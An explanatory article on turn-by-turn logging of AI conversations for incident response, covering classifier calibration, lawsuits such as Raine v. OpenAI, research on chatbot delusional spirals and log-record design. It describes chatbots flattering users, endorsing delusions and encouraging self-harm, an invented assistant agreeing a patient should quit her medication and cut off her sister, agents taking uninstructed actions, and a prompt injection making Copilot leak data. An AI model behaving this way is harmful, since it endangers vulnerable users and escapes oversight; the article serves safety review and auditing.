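# Logging AI conversations turn by turn for incident response and later review

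## What a turn-by-turn conversation log is and who uses it

A turn-by-turn conversation log records an exchange between a person and an AI system in order, with an entry and a measure of risk for each step. Companies that build, sell or test AI systems keep these logs so that someone can later find out how a harmful conversation came about.

Suppose a mother complains that a company's homework assistant has been advising her son on how to hide from his family that he is not eating. The investigator wants to know how a homework conversation got there, and a screenshot of the worst reply won't show that. The boy may have asked for the advice outright, or the conversation may have drifted over an hour from a biology project on nutrition to fasting, and then to hiding it. The company may have given the assistant a standing instruction to encourage pupils whatever they proposed. Its safety software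 may have detected the danger without anyone noticing the alert, or may have missed it. The investigator can find out which of these happened from a log with an entry for every step.

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. Some AI systems are agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web search or an email program. For an agent, a turn is one model output with its tool calls and their results. A *conversation* is the ordered series of turns that share one context, which is the text the model receives as input when it writes. A *log record* is the stored entry for one turn and holds the turn's content, circumstances and scores.

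A *risk score* is a number, here from 0 to 1, that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a judge (a general language model instructed to grade text) assigns for one category of harm, such as self-harm. The operator picks a *threshold*, the score at or above which the system acts or triggers a review. A *flag* marks a turn or conversation whose score reaches the threshold. Suppose the boy's conversation ran to fourteen turns, with self-harm scores of 0.35 at turn nine, 0.81 at turn twelve and under 0.1 everywhere else. A threshold of 0.7 would flag only turn twelve, but the investigator would still want to read turn nine.

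### How a classifier turns text into a score

Many safety classifiers are themselves language models, which researchers call guard models. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how one of these yields a number. The operator gives the guard model an instruction that describes what is unsafe, followed by the text to check, which is either a user's message alone or the message together with the reply. The guard model then does what every language model does: it computes a raw score for each word that could come next. Only two of those words matter here, "safe" and "unsafe" (some guard models use "yes" and "no"). The software takes the raw score *u* for "unsafe" and *s* for "safe", ignores all the others, and rescales the pair so that the two results add up to 1:

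risk score = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

where e is the constant 2.718. If the raw scores are 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the sum is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. When "unsafe" comes out ahead, the guard model goes on to name a category of harm. Other designs return a separate number for every category at once.

The number reflects how strongly the guard model's training favours one word over another after a text of that sort, not how harmful the text is. The model produces a number even for text unlike anything in its training data. A score of 0.88 means an 88 per cent chance that the turn is harmful only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 88 in 100 of the turns it scores near 0.88 are harmful.

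Liu and colleagues checked this for nine guard models on public benchmarks. They grouped each model's predictions by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were correct, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more predictions. The best model for user messages had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points, and the best for replies had 11.4. A gap above 10 is usually considered poor. Three well-known guard models made most of their predictions with more than 90 per cent confidence. The gap also varied between datasets. Llama-Guard's was 9 points on one set of user messages and 68 on another.

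Those guard models date from 2024 or earlier, so their figures are no substitute for testing the classifier a company runs now. Newer models call for the same caution, because a score computed in this way is not guaranteed to be calibrated. Scores from commercial moderation services are even harder to interpret as probabilities, which is why Liu and colleagues left those services out of the study. An investigator should treat a score of 0.81 as one classifier's output rather than a reliable probability. Low scores can mislead too, because a score of 0.05 amounts to 95 per cent confidence in "safe", and that confidence may be too high.

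### Chat history, engineering trace, live moderation and audit log

An investigator who asks a company for "the logs" of a conversation may receive any of several kinds of records, most of which will not contain enough information to answer the investigator's question.

The chat history is the record the user can scroll back through, and it is where the mother's screenshot comes from. It exists for the user's convenience, and in many products the user can edit or delete it. It usually leaves out the company's standing instructions to the model, the documents the software fetched in the background, and all risk scores.

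Engineers keep a trace to fix faults. It records details such as how long each call took, which component failed and what a tool returned, and it can contain more technical detail than any other record the company holds. Fixing faults rarely requires every conversation, so engineers may keep only a sample, shorten long texts and delete traces after a few weeks, which leaves no trace for investigating a complaint that arrives in the second month.

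Live moderation is more an activity than a record. During the conversation, software scores the message or the reply and then blocks it, redirects the user (to a helpline, say) or lets it through. Scoring and acting are separate steps, so an application can do the first without the second. OpenAI, for example, lets developers request moderation scores for both the input and the output along with a generated reply. The model still generates the reply as normal, and the developer's application has to act on the scores before it shows the text to anyone. The homework company could therefore have received a score of 0.81 and displayed the reply anyway. Nobody can establish afterwards whether this happened unless the company stored the score and the decision next to the turn.

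A turn-by-turn conversation log is a kind of audit log, a record for later review by people who were not there. Its owner has to record every turn in order, with the scores and the decisions that followed from them, and protect the log from alteration by anyone, including the staff whose work is under review. Zorz (2026) reported in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants federal bodies to shape their logging around whether they can use the logs when an attack happens. This is a good test for security logs in general, and a company can fail it even if it stores a large number of traces.

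### Who keeps a log, and what each can see

The developer, which trains the model and sells access to it, sees traffic from many customers at once. A service provider may detect malicious activity sooner than any single customer because it can correlate events across all of them, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current incident response guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The same should hold for conversations. One example in *AI Incident Management*, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented at a NIST workshop, is a state actor that uses several accounts with one AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. The provider is best placed to compare those accounts. However, the developer mostly cannot see who the user is, what the customer's application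 did with the reply, or what the user went on to do. Some contracts also forbid it to keep the text.

By contrast, a company that builds a product on someone else's model, such as the homework company, can see the user's account, the standing instruction it wrote, the documents its software fetched and what appeared on the user's screen. It can't see the model's inner workings or similar conversations at other firms, and it gets the developer's risk scores only if the developer shares them. Even a good security team may not fill these gaps. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* (2026) reports that participants in the same NIST workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection (text planted in a web page or file that the model treats as a command), changes in a model's behaviour, and unauthorised actions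 by an agent.

Evaluators, who run tests on a model, control the whole setting and can in principle record the task, the tools, every output and the state of the machines. Their logs have become evidence because agents under test sometimes do things that nobody asked for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, uses the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write for AI under an executive order.) An action that results from a prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. To classify an incident, an evaluator must therefore know what the agent had read before it acted, as well as what it did. The weakness of an evaluator's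 log is that it documents behaviour under test, without real users such as a fourteen-year-old with an eating disorder.

A serious investigation will often need records from more than one of these parties, who may never have agreed to share them. A company that expects to need its supplier's records should therefore write that into the contract in advance. ExecutiveGov also reported calls at the workshop for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities, and Nelson and colleagues want contracts to define who does what in an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice that announced the workshop's findings, still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

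### What the log supplies at each stage of incident response

Incident response is the organised work of dealing with a harmful event, from preparing for it to making changes afterwards. NIST's 2012 guidance described it as a cycle of four phases, which a separate team could usually complete in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents are now frequent and recovery can take weeks or months, so the 2025 revision spreads the work across the whole organisation under six headings. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Improvement, which is part of Identify, continues throughout. Respond includes both containing an incident and investigating it. If those two are separated, the stages are prepare, detect, contain, investigate, recover and learn.

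The guidance does not fit harmful conversations perfectly. It is for cybersecurity incidents, as Nelson (2026) noted in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, and nobody broke into the homework assistant. Raunak and Cihon put such cases in a separate category, misuse or malfunction, and their examples include a model that encourages a user's delusions or self-harm. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a second part of its guidance for that category and plans to examine how logging should change. Until that work appears, anyone who applies the stages to conversations is adapting them. The adaptation is sound enough, since an investigator has to establish the order, cause and extent of events whether or not there was an intruder.

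To prepare, a company needs to have the log in place before an incident, along with a policy on who responds and decisions about thresholds, access and storage time (the last partly a matter of law). Nelson and colleagues give creating log records medium priority, treating it as direct support for response rather than a core part of it. That looks too low for AI conversations. An AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, and workshop participants cited by ExecutiveGov saw this as an obstacle to forensic work, because investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. Anything the company did not record may therefore be lost. Many firms are behind on preparation in general. In the speaker abstracts NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote that organisations deploy AI systems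 faster than they update their response plans.

People cannot read every event when looking for incidents, so Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use software to narrow events down to a number people can examine, and to review logs by hand where automation falls short. In a conversation log, the software filters by risk score. A flag marks only a possible incident, and staff declare an incident when the facts meet criteria set in advance, taking known false alarms into account.

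**Containing** an incident means stopping it from spreading or continuing. Responders can use the log to see whether the conversation is still open, which account it belongs to and, for an agent, which tools it has used. They can also search the log for other conversations of the same kind. Nelson and colleagues consider this step essential, because a team that looks only at the known target may underestimate the incident and let it continue elsewhere. When a child is at risk in the conversation, there is no case for leaving the attacker alone for a while to learn more, as there can be in an ordinary intrusion.

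**Investigate.** The order of the records matters most here. Nelson and colleagues ask investigators to determine the sequence of events, what each event involved, and the underlying cause. For the homework assistant, investigators would read from turn one alongside the standing instruction and work out what had changed by turn nine. They must also record their own steps and preserve the integrity and origin of the data they collect. Those data count as evidence even though not every case needs formal chain-of-custody procedures, which document everyone who has handled a piece of evidence.

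During recovery, the company returns the system to normal service and confirms that it works properly. It can compare classifier scores from before and after a repair, provided that the classifier has stayed the same. It also needs to check the logging. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to confirm that monitors, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent.

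Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations write a report after an incident, but share lessons as soon as they find them instead of waiting for recovery to end. One improvement they suggest is identifying techniques that existing detection tools fail to flag. A stored conversation makes this practical because the homework company can run a revised classifier over the same fourteen turns and check whether it now flags turn nine.

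## What reviewing single messages misses

A revised classifier can flag turn nine of the homework conversation only if something in turn nine looks dangerous. Some harmful conversations contain no such turn. A classifier that receives the turns one at a time will pass every turn in these conversations, and a human reviewer may too, because the harm comes from the turns in combination.

In the following invented conversation, a woman who takes a prescribed medicine writes to a general-purpose assistant over about ten days. A classifier scores each turn for harm to the user without seeing the other turns.

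| Turn | The user's message | The assistant's reply | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She has slept badly for two weeks and blames stress. | It agrees and suggests a regular bedtime. | 0.05 |
| 2 | She now wonders whether her tablets are the cause. | It agrees that they probably are. | 0.10 |
| 3 | Her sister wants her to keep taking them and won't listen to her. | It agrees that her sister is not listening. | 0.20 |
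| 4 | She felt more like herself before the prescription. | It agrees that she knows her own body best. | 0.25 |
| 5 | She skipped a dose, slept well and thinks this proves her right. | It agrees that this is a good sign. | 0.35 |
| 6 | She wants to stop the tablets without asking her doctor, who would only argue. | It agrees that the decision is hers. | 0.40 |
| 7 | She has stopped. Her sister is upset, and she is thinking of breaking off contact. | It agrees that she deserves people who support her. | 0.45 |
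| 8 | She asks for a short, polite note telling her sister not to get in touch. | It agrees that this is for the best and writes the note. | 0.30 |

The highest score is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the software flags nothing and no reviewer opens the conversation. Yet by the end, a patient has given up her treatment without medical advice and cut off the one person who objected. A careful person who saw any one of these rows alone might give it a similar score.

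### Why each turn looks acceptable

The meaning of a message depends on what came before it. The score drops to 0.30 at turn eight because the message, read alone, is a request for help with a polite note to a relative. The previous seven turns show that with this note, the woman loses the only person urging her to stay on her treatment.

Harm can also build up from turns that are each acceptable. Most of these replies are things a kind friend might say. People do know their own bodies, and adults may decide whether to take a medicine. But the assistant agrees eight times in a row and never suggests calling the doctor. A reviewer can see this omission only by reading the whole series. SIM-VAIL, a test with simulated users, found that risk scores rise over the turns of a conversation, as they do in this invented example.

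Finally, the cause may be an earlier reply by the model. At turn six the woman seems to have made up her mind, and a reviewer who starts there will conclude that the assistant merely went along with her. But at turn two she only suspected the tablets, and the assistant told her she was probably right. That reply stayed in the context, where it could shape the model's later replies, and the woman could build on it too.

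Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure such effects in chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each of 390,447 messages according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message gives a push to the messages after it, and the push fades with each turn. After *k* turns, what remains of the push is

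β × e^(−λk)

where β is its initial strength and λ the rate at which it fades. A user's delusional message gave the chatbot a strong push that faded fast (β = 5.68, λ = 1.51). The chatbot's own delusional messages gave its later ones a weaker push that lasted longer (β = 1.25, λ = 0.27). After three turns, about 0.06 is left of the user's push and 0.56 of the chatbot's.

The lasting effects of delusional messages also add up when the messages come close together, and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. On average, the accumulated effect of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones was larger than any other influence in the model, including the users' influence on the chatbots. It was 1.09 in log-odds, which roughly triples the odds that the next chatbot message will endorse a delusion. The chatbots seemed to influence the users too, since a version of the statistical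 model without that influence fitted the logs significantly worse.

The method shows that earlier messages help predict later ones, not that they cause them, since a worsening illness could produce the same pattern. The labels are also rough. Most human raters disagreed with about a quarter of the labels that marked a chatbot message as delusional, and with a third of those that marked a user message as delusional. The 19 people studied all felt harmed by chatbots, so they don't represent users in general. Still, the finding gives investigators a good reason to read back from a harmful reply through the model's earlier replies, rather than stopping at the user message just before it.

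### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The classifier raised no alarms in the invented conversation, but the plaintiffs in a real lawsuit say that a classifier raised hundreds in the conversation history at issue.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the passages of their complaint about the company's moderation records. These passages are allegations that no court has ruled on.

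The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence above 50 per cent and 23 with a confidence above 90 per cent. The systems flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. OpenAI's moderation software gave the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, a self-harm score of 0 per cent, although the image followed months of conversation about suicide.

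If these figures are right, scoring single messages repeatedly detected the danger, but the parents describe a failure to act on the pattern. Someone who looked at one flagged message at a time, with no count of the others, could not have known that the weekly number had risen about sevenfold or more. The image illustrates a different weakness. The image classifier may have failed, but either way, a reader who had followed the preceding months would have had far more to go on than the picture.

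The weekly count of flagged messages may have risen partly because Adam was using ChatGPT more. According to the complaint, he was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March, and anyone who writes more messages will get more flags, even if the share of worrying messages stays the same. An investigator would want each week's total number of messages alongside the flags to help explain the rise, though 20 flagged messages a week from a 16-year-old boy call for a response whatever the total.

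OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. Its lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Insurance Journal reported that they also wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else.

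Both sides therefore argue from the whole log. The parents rely on how the conversations built up over months, while OpenAI has complained that the parents quoted selected portions that need more context, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI filed the fuller logs with the court under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading.

The parents also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. Some of those mentions may well be part of the 100 or more directions to seek help, since a message that offers a crisis line usually names the crisis. Both counts could be accurate, but neither shows what Adam wrote before and after each direction to seek help, or whether ChatGPT's next replies stayed consistent with it. Reviewers need a record of every turn in sequence to see this.

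The parents also allege in the complaint that OpenAI designed the model for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely with isolated prompts. They infer this from a safety document for a later model, GPT-5, so this allegation is weaker than those based on Adam's own records.

The case is still at an early stage. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines' (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The latest reported step is an order settling which lawyers will lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves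 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). No trial date or verdict has been reported.

One of the newer suits resembles the invented conversation. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medication. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (IBTimes UK) reports that they also allege it told her before a medical appointment not to mention the reduction. OpenAI has not yet answered in court, and its spokesperson said that she had used a model the company has since withdrawn. If the account is accurate, a reviewer might have spotted the schedule in a single reply, but the advice about the appointment would be much harder to judge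 without the schedule.

### What real transcripts show about later turns

Lawsuits reveal extreme cases one at a time, as the parties present them. Two research groups have studied real transcripts more systematically.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. Mehta and colleagues appear to have studied the same 19 people, since both papers count exactly the same number of delusional messages. The two papers therefore do not confirm each other independently.

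The researchers defined 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A language model then read each message and the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. A score counted as a match if it was at least seven for some codes, or at least nine for others. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time.

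Moore and colleagues' main result on conversation length comes from a regression. For each message, they counted the messages still to come and compared messages with and without a given code at the same relative position in the conversation. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient were also associated with longer conversations. They suggest that such talk may keep people engaged or may result from heavy use, and that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on.

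The regression relates a message to how long the conversation continues after it, so it does not show that chatbots claim to be sentient only late in a conversation. An early declaration of love followed by a thousand messages would produce the same result. The study also has no comparison group of people who had long conversations and came to no harm.

The logs are better evidence for the point about turns that are each acceptable. Chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in about 65 per cent of their messages, and in 37.5 per cent they said that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance. Encouraging replies are normal in a harmless chat, and a classifier that flagged every one would have flagged most of these chatbots' messages. A reviewer learns something only by seeing that the encouragement continued for hundreds of messages while the user's beliefs grew stranger.

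Moore and colleagues also looked at what the chatbots did after the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. A reviewer who samples a good reply may therefore misjudge the rest of the log.

Even three earlier messages sometimes gave too little context. The language model and one of the three human raters read one chatbot message as an attempt to stop the user from hurting someone else. When the researchers reviewed it, they concluded that the user seemed to be the one in danger.

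A second study, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), starts from ordinary conversations and tests whether problems appear after a clean start. It presents a benchmark of behaviours that may encourage unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, such as flattery, pretending to have human experiences, or offering to replace other people. The material comes from WildChat, a research collection of real, anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The main part tests models on 969 opening messages, many of them rewritten, with 3,147 checks for particular violations.

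For the multi-turn part, the researchers found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which a violation appeared only after the first exchange, and attached 728 checks to them. Each of 16 models received the real conversation up to each user message and wrote its own reply, which another model judged. A check counted as violated if the model failed it in at least one reply.

| | Grok-4.7 | GPT-6-Astra |
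|---|---|---|
| Checks violated, opening messages | 13.8% | 19.2% |
| Checks violated, multi-turn conversations | 20.1% | 24.0% |

These two models had the lowest violation rates in both settings. Grok-4.7 violated at least one check in 39 per cent of the conversations, compared with 32 per cent of the opening messages. All 15 models tested in both settings did worse on this measure in the longer conversations.

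Part of the increase is arithmetic. If a model has a one in ten chance of failing a check on each reply, independently each time, it will fail at least once in three replies 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³), without getting any worse as the conversation proceeds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that each check in the multi-turn part spans several replies, so the comparison doesn't prove that models deteriorate. The explanation hardly matters to a log reviewer, because the user received a bad reply either way.

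How the conversations were selected also limits the result. Huang and colleagues kept conversations because something went wrong after the opening, so the 229 show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The models also continued from ChatGPT's earlier replies instead of their own, which leaves out the effect that Mehta and colleagues tried to measure. WildChat excludes conversations flagged as toxic or identified as coming from minors, and five turns is very short compared with the 19 users' logs. *DelusionEval* (2026) similarly criticizes general chat collections for lacking the long conversations and emotional dynamics that occur when vulnerable people use chatbots.

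### OpenAI's safety summaries

Reviewing a whole conversation can also miss context if the user starts a new one every day. If the woman in the invented example had started a new conversation before turn eight, a reviewer who read all of it would have found only a polite note to a sister.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 14 May 2026) describes a partial remedy in which a specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier context that may matter for safety. ChatGPT can draw on them in a later conversation when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. It also trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to warning signs that build up within one conversation.

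The company tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without them.

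All these figures come from OpenAI's internal tests, and the company published the improvements without the starting levels. If the 50 per cent is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 20 to 30 in every hundred, or from 60 to 90. The accuracy score also leaves room for errors, and an error in a summary can influence conversations in which the user never said anything of the kind. An investigator therefore needs the original turns as well as the summary.

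The change covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The woman in the invented conversation never threatens herself or anyone else, so it is doubtful whether the system would write a summary about her.

### Where a single message is enough

The most obvious advantage of reviewing single messages is speed. Software that may block a reply has to decide before the user sees it, and one turn is quick to process.

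Reviewing single messages also takes less compute than re-reading the conversation, and the difference grows with the conversation's length. A classifier that re-reads the whole conversation after every turn processes n(n + 1)/2 turns of text for *n* turns, which is 36 instead of eight for the invented conversation. The longest conversation that Moore and colleagues collected ran to roughly 2,500 turns, for which the classifier would process more than three million. An operator can limit this by re-reading only occasionally, or re-reading only the last few turns, but loses some of the context.

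Privacy concerns support the same conclusion. A reviewer who opens the woman's conversation learns about her health, her medicine and a family quarrel. That intrusion might be justified in her case, but most conversations are harmless, and their users would have good reason to object if staff read them in full to make sure.

Some harms are clear from a single message, such as a direct statement of suicidal intent. In the logs of the 19 users, the language model marked 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers who checked every one confirmed 69, or 85 per cent. For violent thoughts they confirmed 82 of 133, or 62 per cent. The model's input included three earlier messages, and nobody knows how many cases it missed, but a model can evidently detect explicit statements without the whole conversation.

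How models compare on opening messages can even predict a good deal about how they compare in longer conversations. In the *EUDAIMONIA* tests of 15 models, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 were exceptions, falling from fifth and sixth place to eleventh and fourteenth, mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in the longer conversations.

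A common compromise is to run a cheap classifier on everything and send only the suspicious cases to a better, more expensive judge. Huang and colleagues built their benchmark this way because running a leading model over all 3.2 million user messages in WildChat would have cost too much, even for a single type of violation. But the judge can't catch violations that the classifier fails to flag. With a threshold of 0.7 on each turn, the conversation about the tablets would never reach the judge, and the company would probably learn of it only when the sister complained.

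## Choosing what each log record contains

The person investigating a complaint may never have used the assistant, and the engineers who built it may have moved to other jobs. The records alone should therefore show what text the model received, what it wrote, what appeared on the user's screen, and what the safety systems did. A field belongs in the record if an investigator would need it to establish any of these four things.

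Logs often fail this test because their designers store only the user's message and the reply. The model usually receives far more text than the user typed, and the user sometimes sees something other than what the model wrote.

### The fields and the questions they answer

A reviewer first has to find the turn's place in the conversation. A conversation identifier and a turn number do this more reliably than the time alone, because the clocks on two machines can disagree by more than the gap between two messages. Each record also needs a branch number and has to identify the record it continues from, because the conversation splits when a user edits an earlier message or asks for another reply. A pseudonymous account identifier links one person's conversations through a code, and the key that matches the code to the user is stored separately. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident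 Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend storing complete inputs and outputs by default, along with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and an identifier for the model or component. For a chat assistant, the country is probably enough location data, since it determines which crisis line or law applies.

To show what the model received, the record has to cover the full input: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and its version, any notes from a memory feature, the documents the software fetched, the user's attachments, and the earlier turns that the software actually sent. For a web page, the log should keep the text itself, because the page behind a link may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

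The log should have separate entries for what the model generated and what the user saw. A filter may withhold or edit a reply, the user may ask for a new one, and a length limit may cut one off mid-sentence. The log should keep every version and mark which ones reached the screen. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, also advises recording where the output went, such as a web page, an email template or a database query. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep that text because it may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan. They caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

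Each record needs the exact model version, because a developer can change the model behind a product name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". An investigator who finds eight agreeing replies over ten days could use the recorded versions to check whether such an update arrived partway through. Each record also needs the settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the seed, a number that starts the random choices. Reusing the seed makes the same output more likely but does not guarantee it.

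For tool calls, the record should hold the tool's name and version, the instructions the model sent, the complete result, any error, and whether a person approved the call. Ezell and colleagues add the state of the tool before, during and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The complete result matters because it may contain a prompt injection. In the EchoLeak vulnerability, a prompt injection in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose confidential data. The public advisories don't give enough detail to establish how and why Copilot complied, and Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), logs kept by the company that runs the tool may give more insight into the tool's own effects, while the deployer's logs may better show how the tool changed the agent's behaviour.

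The record should include each risk score with its category, the name and version of the classifier, the text the classifier read, the threshold in use and the action that followed. If the classifier crashed or timed out, the record should include the error, because an investigator could mistake an empty field for a low score.

The last group records who later reviewed the turn, when, what they decided and why. These entries, and any new scores, should carry their own dates and leave the earlier ones intact. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for researchers, separates "primary" scores, which come with the original log, from "secondary" ones, which come from later analysis. An investigator who finds only the secondary score cannot tell what the company knew at the time.

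### A complete record for turn 5

At turn 5 of the invented conversation, the woman says she skipped a dose and slept well. A record that passes the test could look like the one below. Its hashes are short fingerprints computed from the data, which change if the data change, and are cut to four characters here.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation, turn, branch | C-20417, turn 5, branch 1 |
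| Continues from | Turn 4, branch 1 |
| Account | U-88c2 (pseudonym) |
| Message received | 14 September 2026, 07:52:04 UTC |
| User's message | "I skipped last night's tablet and slept right through. That proves it was the tablets, doesn't it?" (25 tokens) |
| System prompt | Version 12, hash 9c1f (400 tokens) |
| Earlier turns sent | Turns 1 to 4 in full, hashes 41d0, a7e2, 0b95, e63c (720 tokens) |
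| Memory notes | None |
| Retrieved documents | None |
| Attachments | None |
| Whole input | 1,145 tokens, hash 77ab; the model's provider also counted 1,145 |
| Model and settings | Model version of 20 August 2026; temperature 0.7; no seed; limit of 800 tokens |
| Reply generated | "That's a really good sign. It sounds as if your body is telling you something." |
| Other replies | None withheld, regenerated or edited |
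| Shown to the user | Whole reply, 07:52:09 UTC, phone app |
| Tools | Web search available, not called |
| Risk score | Harm to the user, 0.35 |
| Classifier | Version 3.1; read turn 5 only |
| Threshold and action | 0.70; no flag, reply displayed |
| Human decisions | None at the time. Added 2 October 2026: reviewer R-07 opened the record after a complaint from the user's sister |

The stranger can now rule out some explanations. The model received all four earlier turns, including its own agreement at turn 2, so lost context does not explain the reply. It could have searched for the effects of stopping the medicine suddenly, but did not. The safety software worked as its operators had configured it, but the classifier read only one turn. The stranger can next check version 12 of the system prompt, which may have told the assistant to be encouraging.

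The entries that read "none" matter because, if the memory field were blank, the investigator could not tell whether the assistant had no notes on this user or nobody had logged them.

### Storing each text once

A record of the full input sounds expensive, and it is if the log copies the text every time. Chat software normally sends the model the conversation so far at each turn, so the input keeps growing. Suppose that a conversation runs to 100 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, about four characters of English). A log that saves the whole input and reply at every turn stores 1,000 tokens at turn 1, 2,000 at turn 2 and 100,000 at turn 100:

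1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,000 × (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050,000 tokens

If the log stores each turn once and then refers to it by its hash, it stores 100,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of what it would store if each record copied all the earlier turns. For a conversation of *n* turns of equal length, copying takes (n + 1)/2 times as much space, so the saving grows with length and is largest for the long conversations that most need review.

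The references take up little space. If every record lists the hash of each turn up to and including its own, the 100 records contain 5,050 hashes. At 32 bytes each, a common hash length, these take up about 0.16 megabytes. At four bytes a token, the texts themselves take up 0.4 megabytes, compared with 20.2 megabytes for the copies. Having each record refer only to the one before it would save a little more space, but then the log would not show which earlier turns the software had left out of the input.

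The same method works for anything that recurs. Copying a 2,000-token system prompt at every turn would add 200,000 tokens to the log of this conversation. If the log instead stores the prompt once and refers to it by hash, the prompt takes up 2,000 tokens in total across all the conversations that used it.

If someone deletes an old system prompt, every record that refers to it becomes incomplete. The investigator also has to join the referenced pieces exactly as the software did, with the same headings and separators. That is why the sample record includes a hash of the whole input. The investigator computes the hash of the reassembled text and compares it with the recorded one. If they match, the reassembled text is what the software sent.

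### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

Many companies already collect traces through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software a common format for reporting what it does. Its conventions for generative AI specify field names so that tools from different vendors can read the same trace. The conventions still have "Development" status, which means they may change. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* reports that the new repository had no tagged release.

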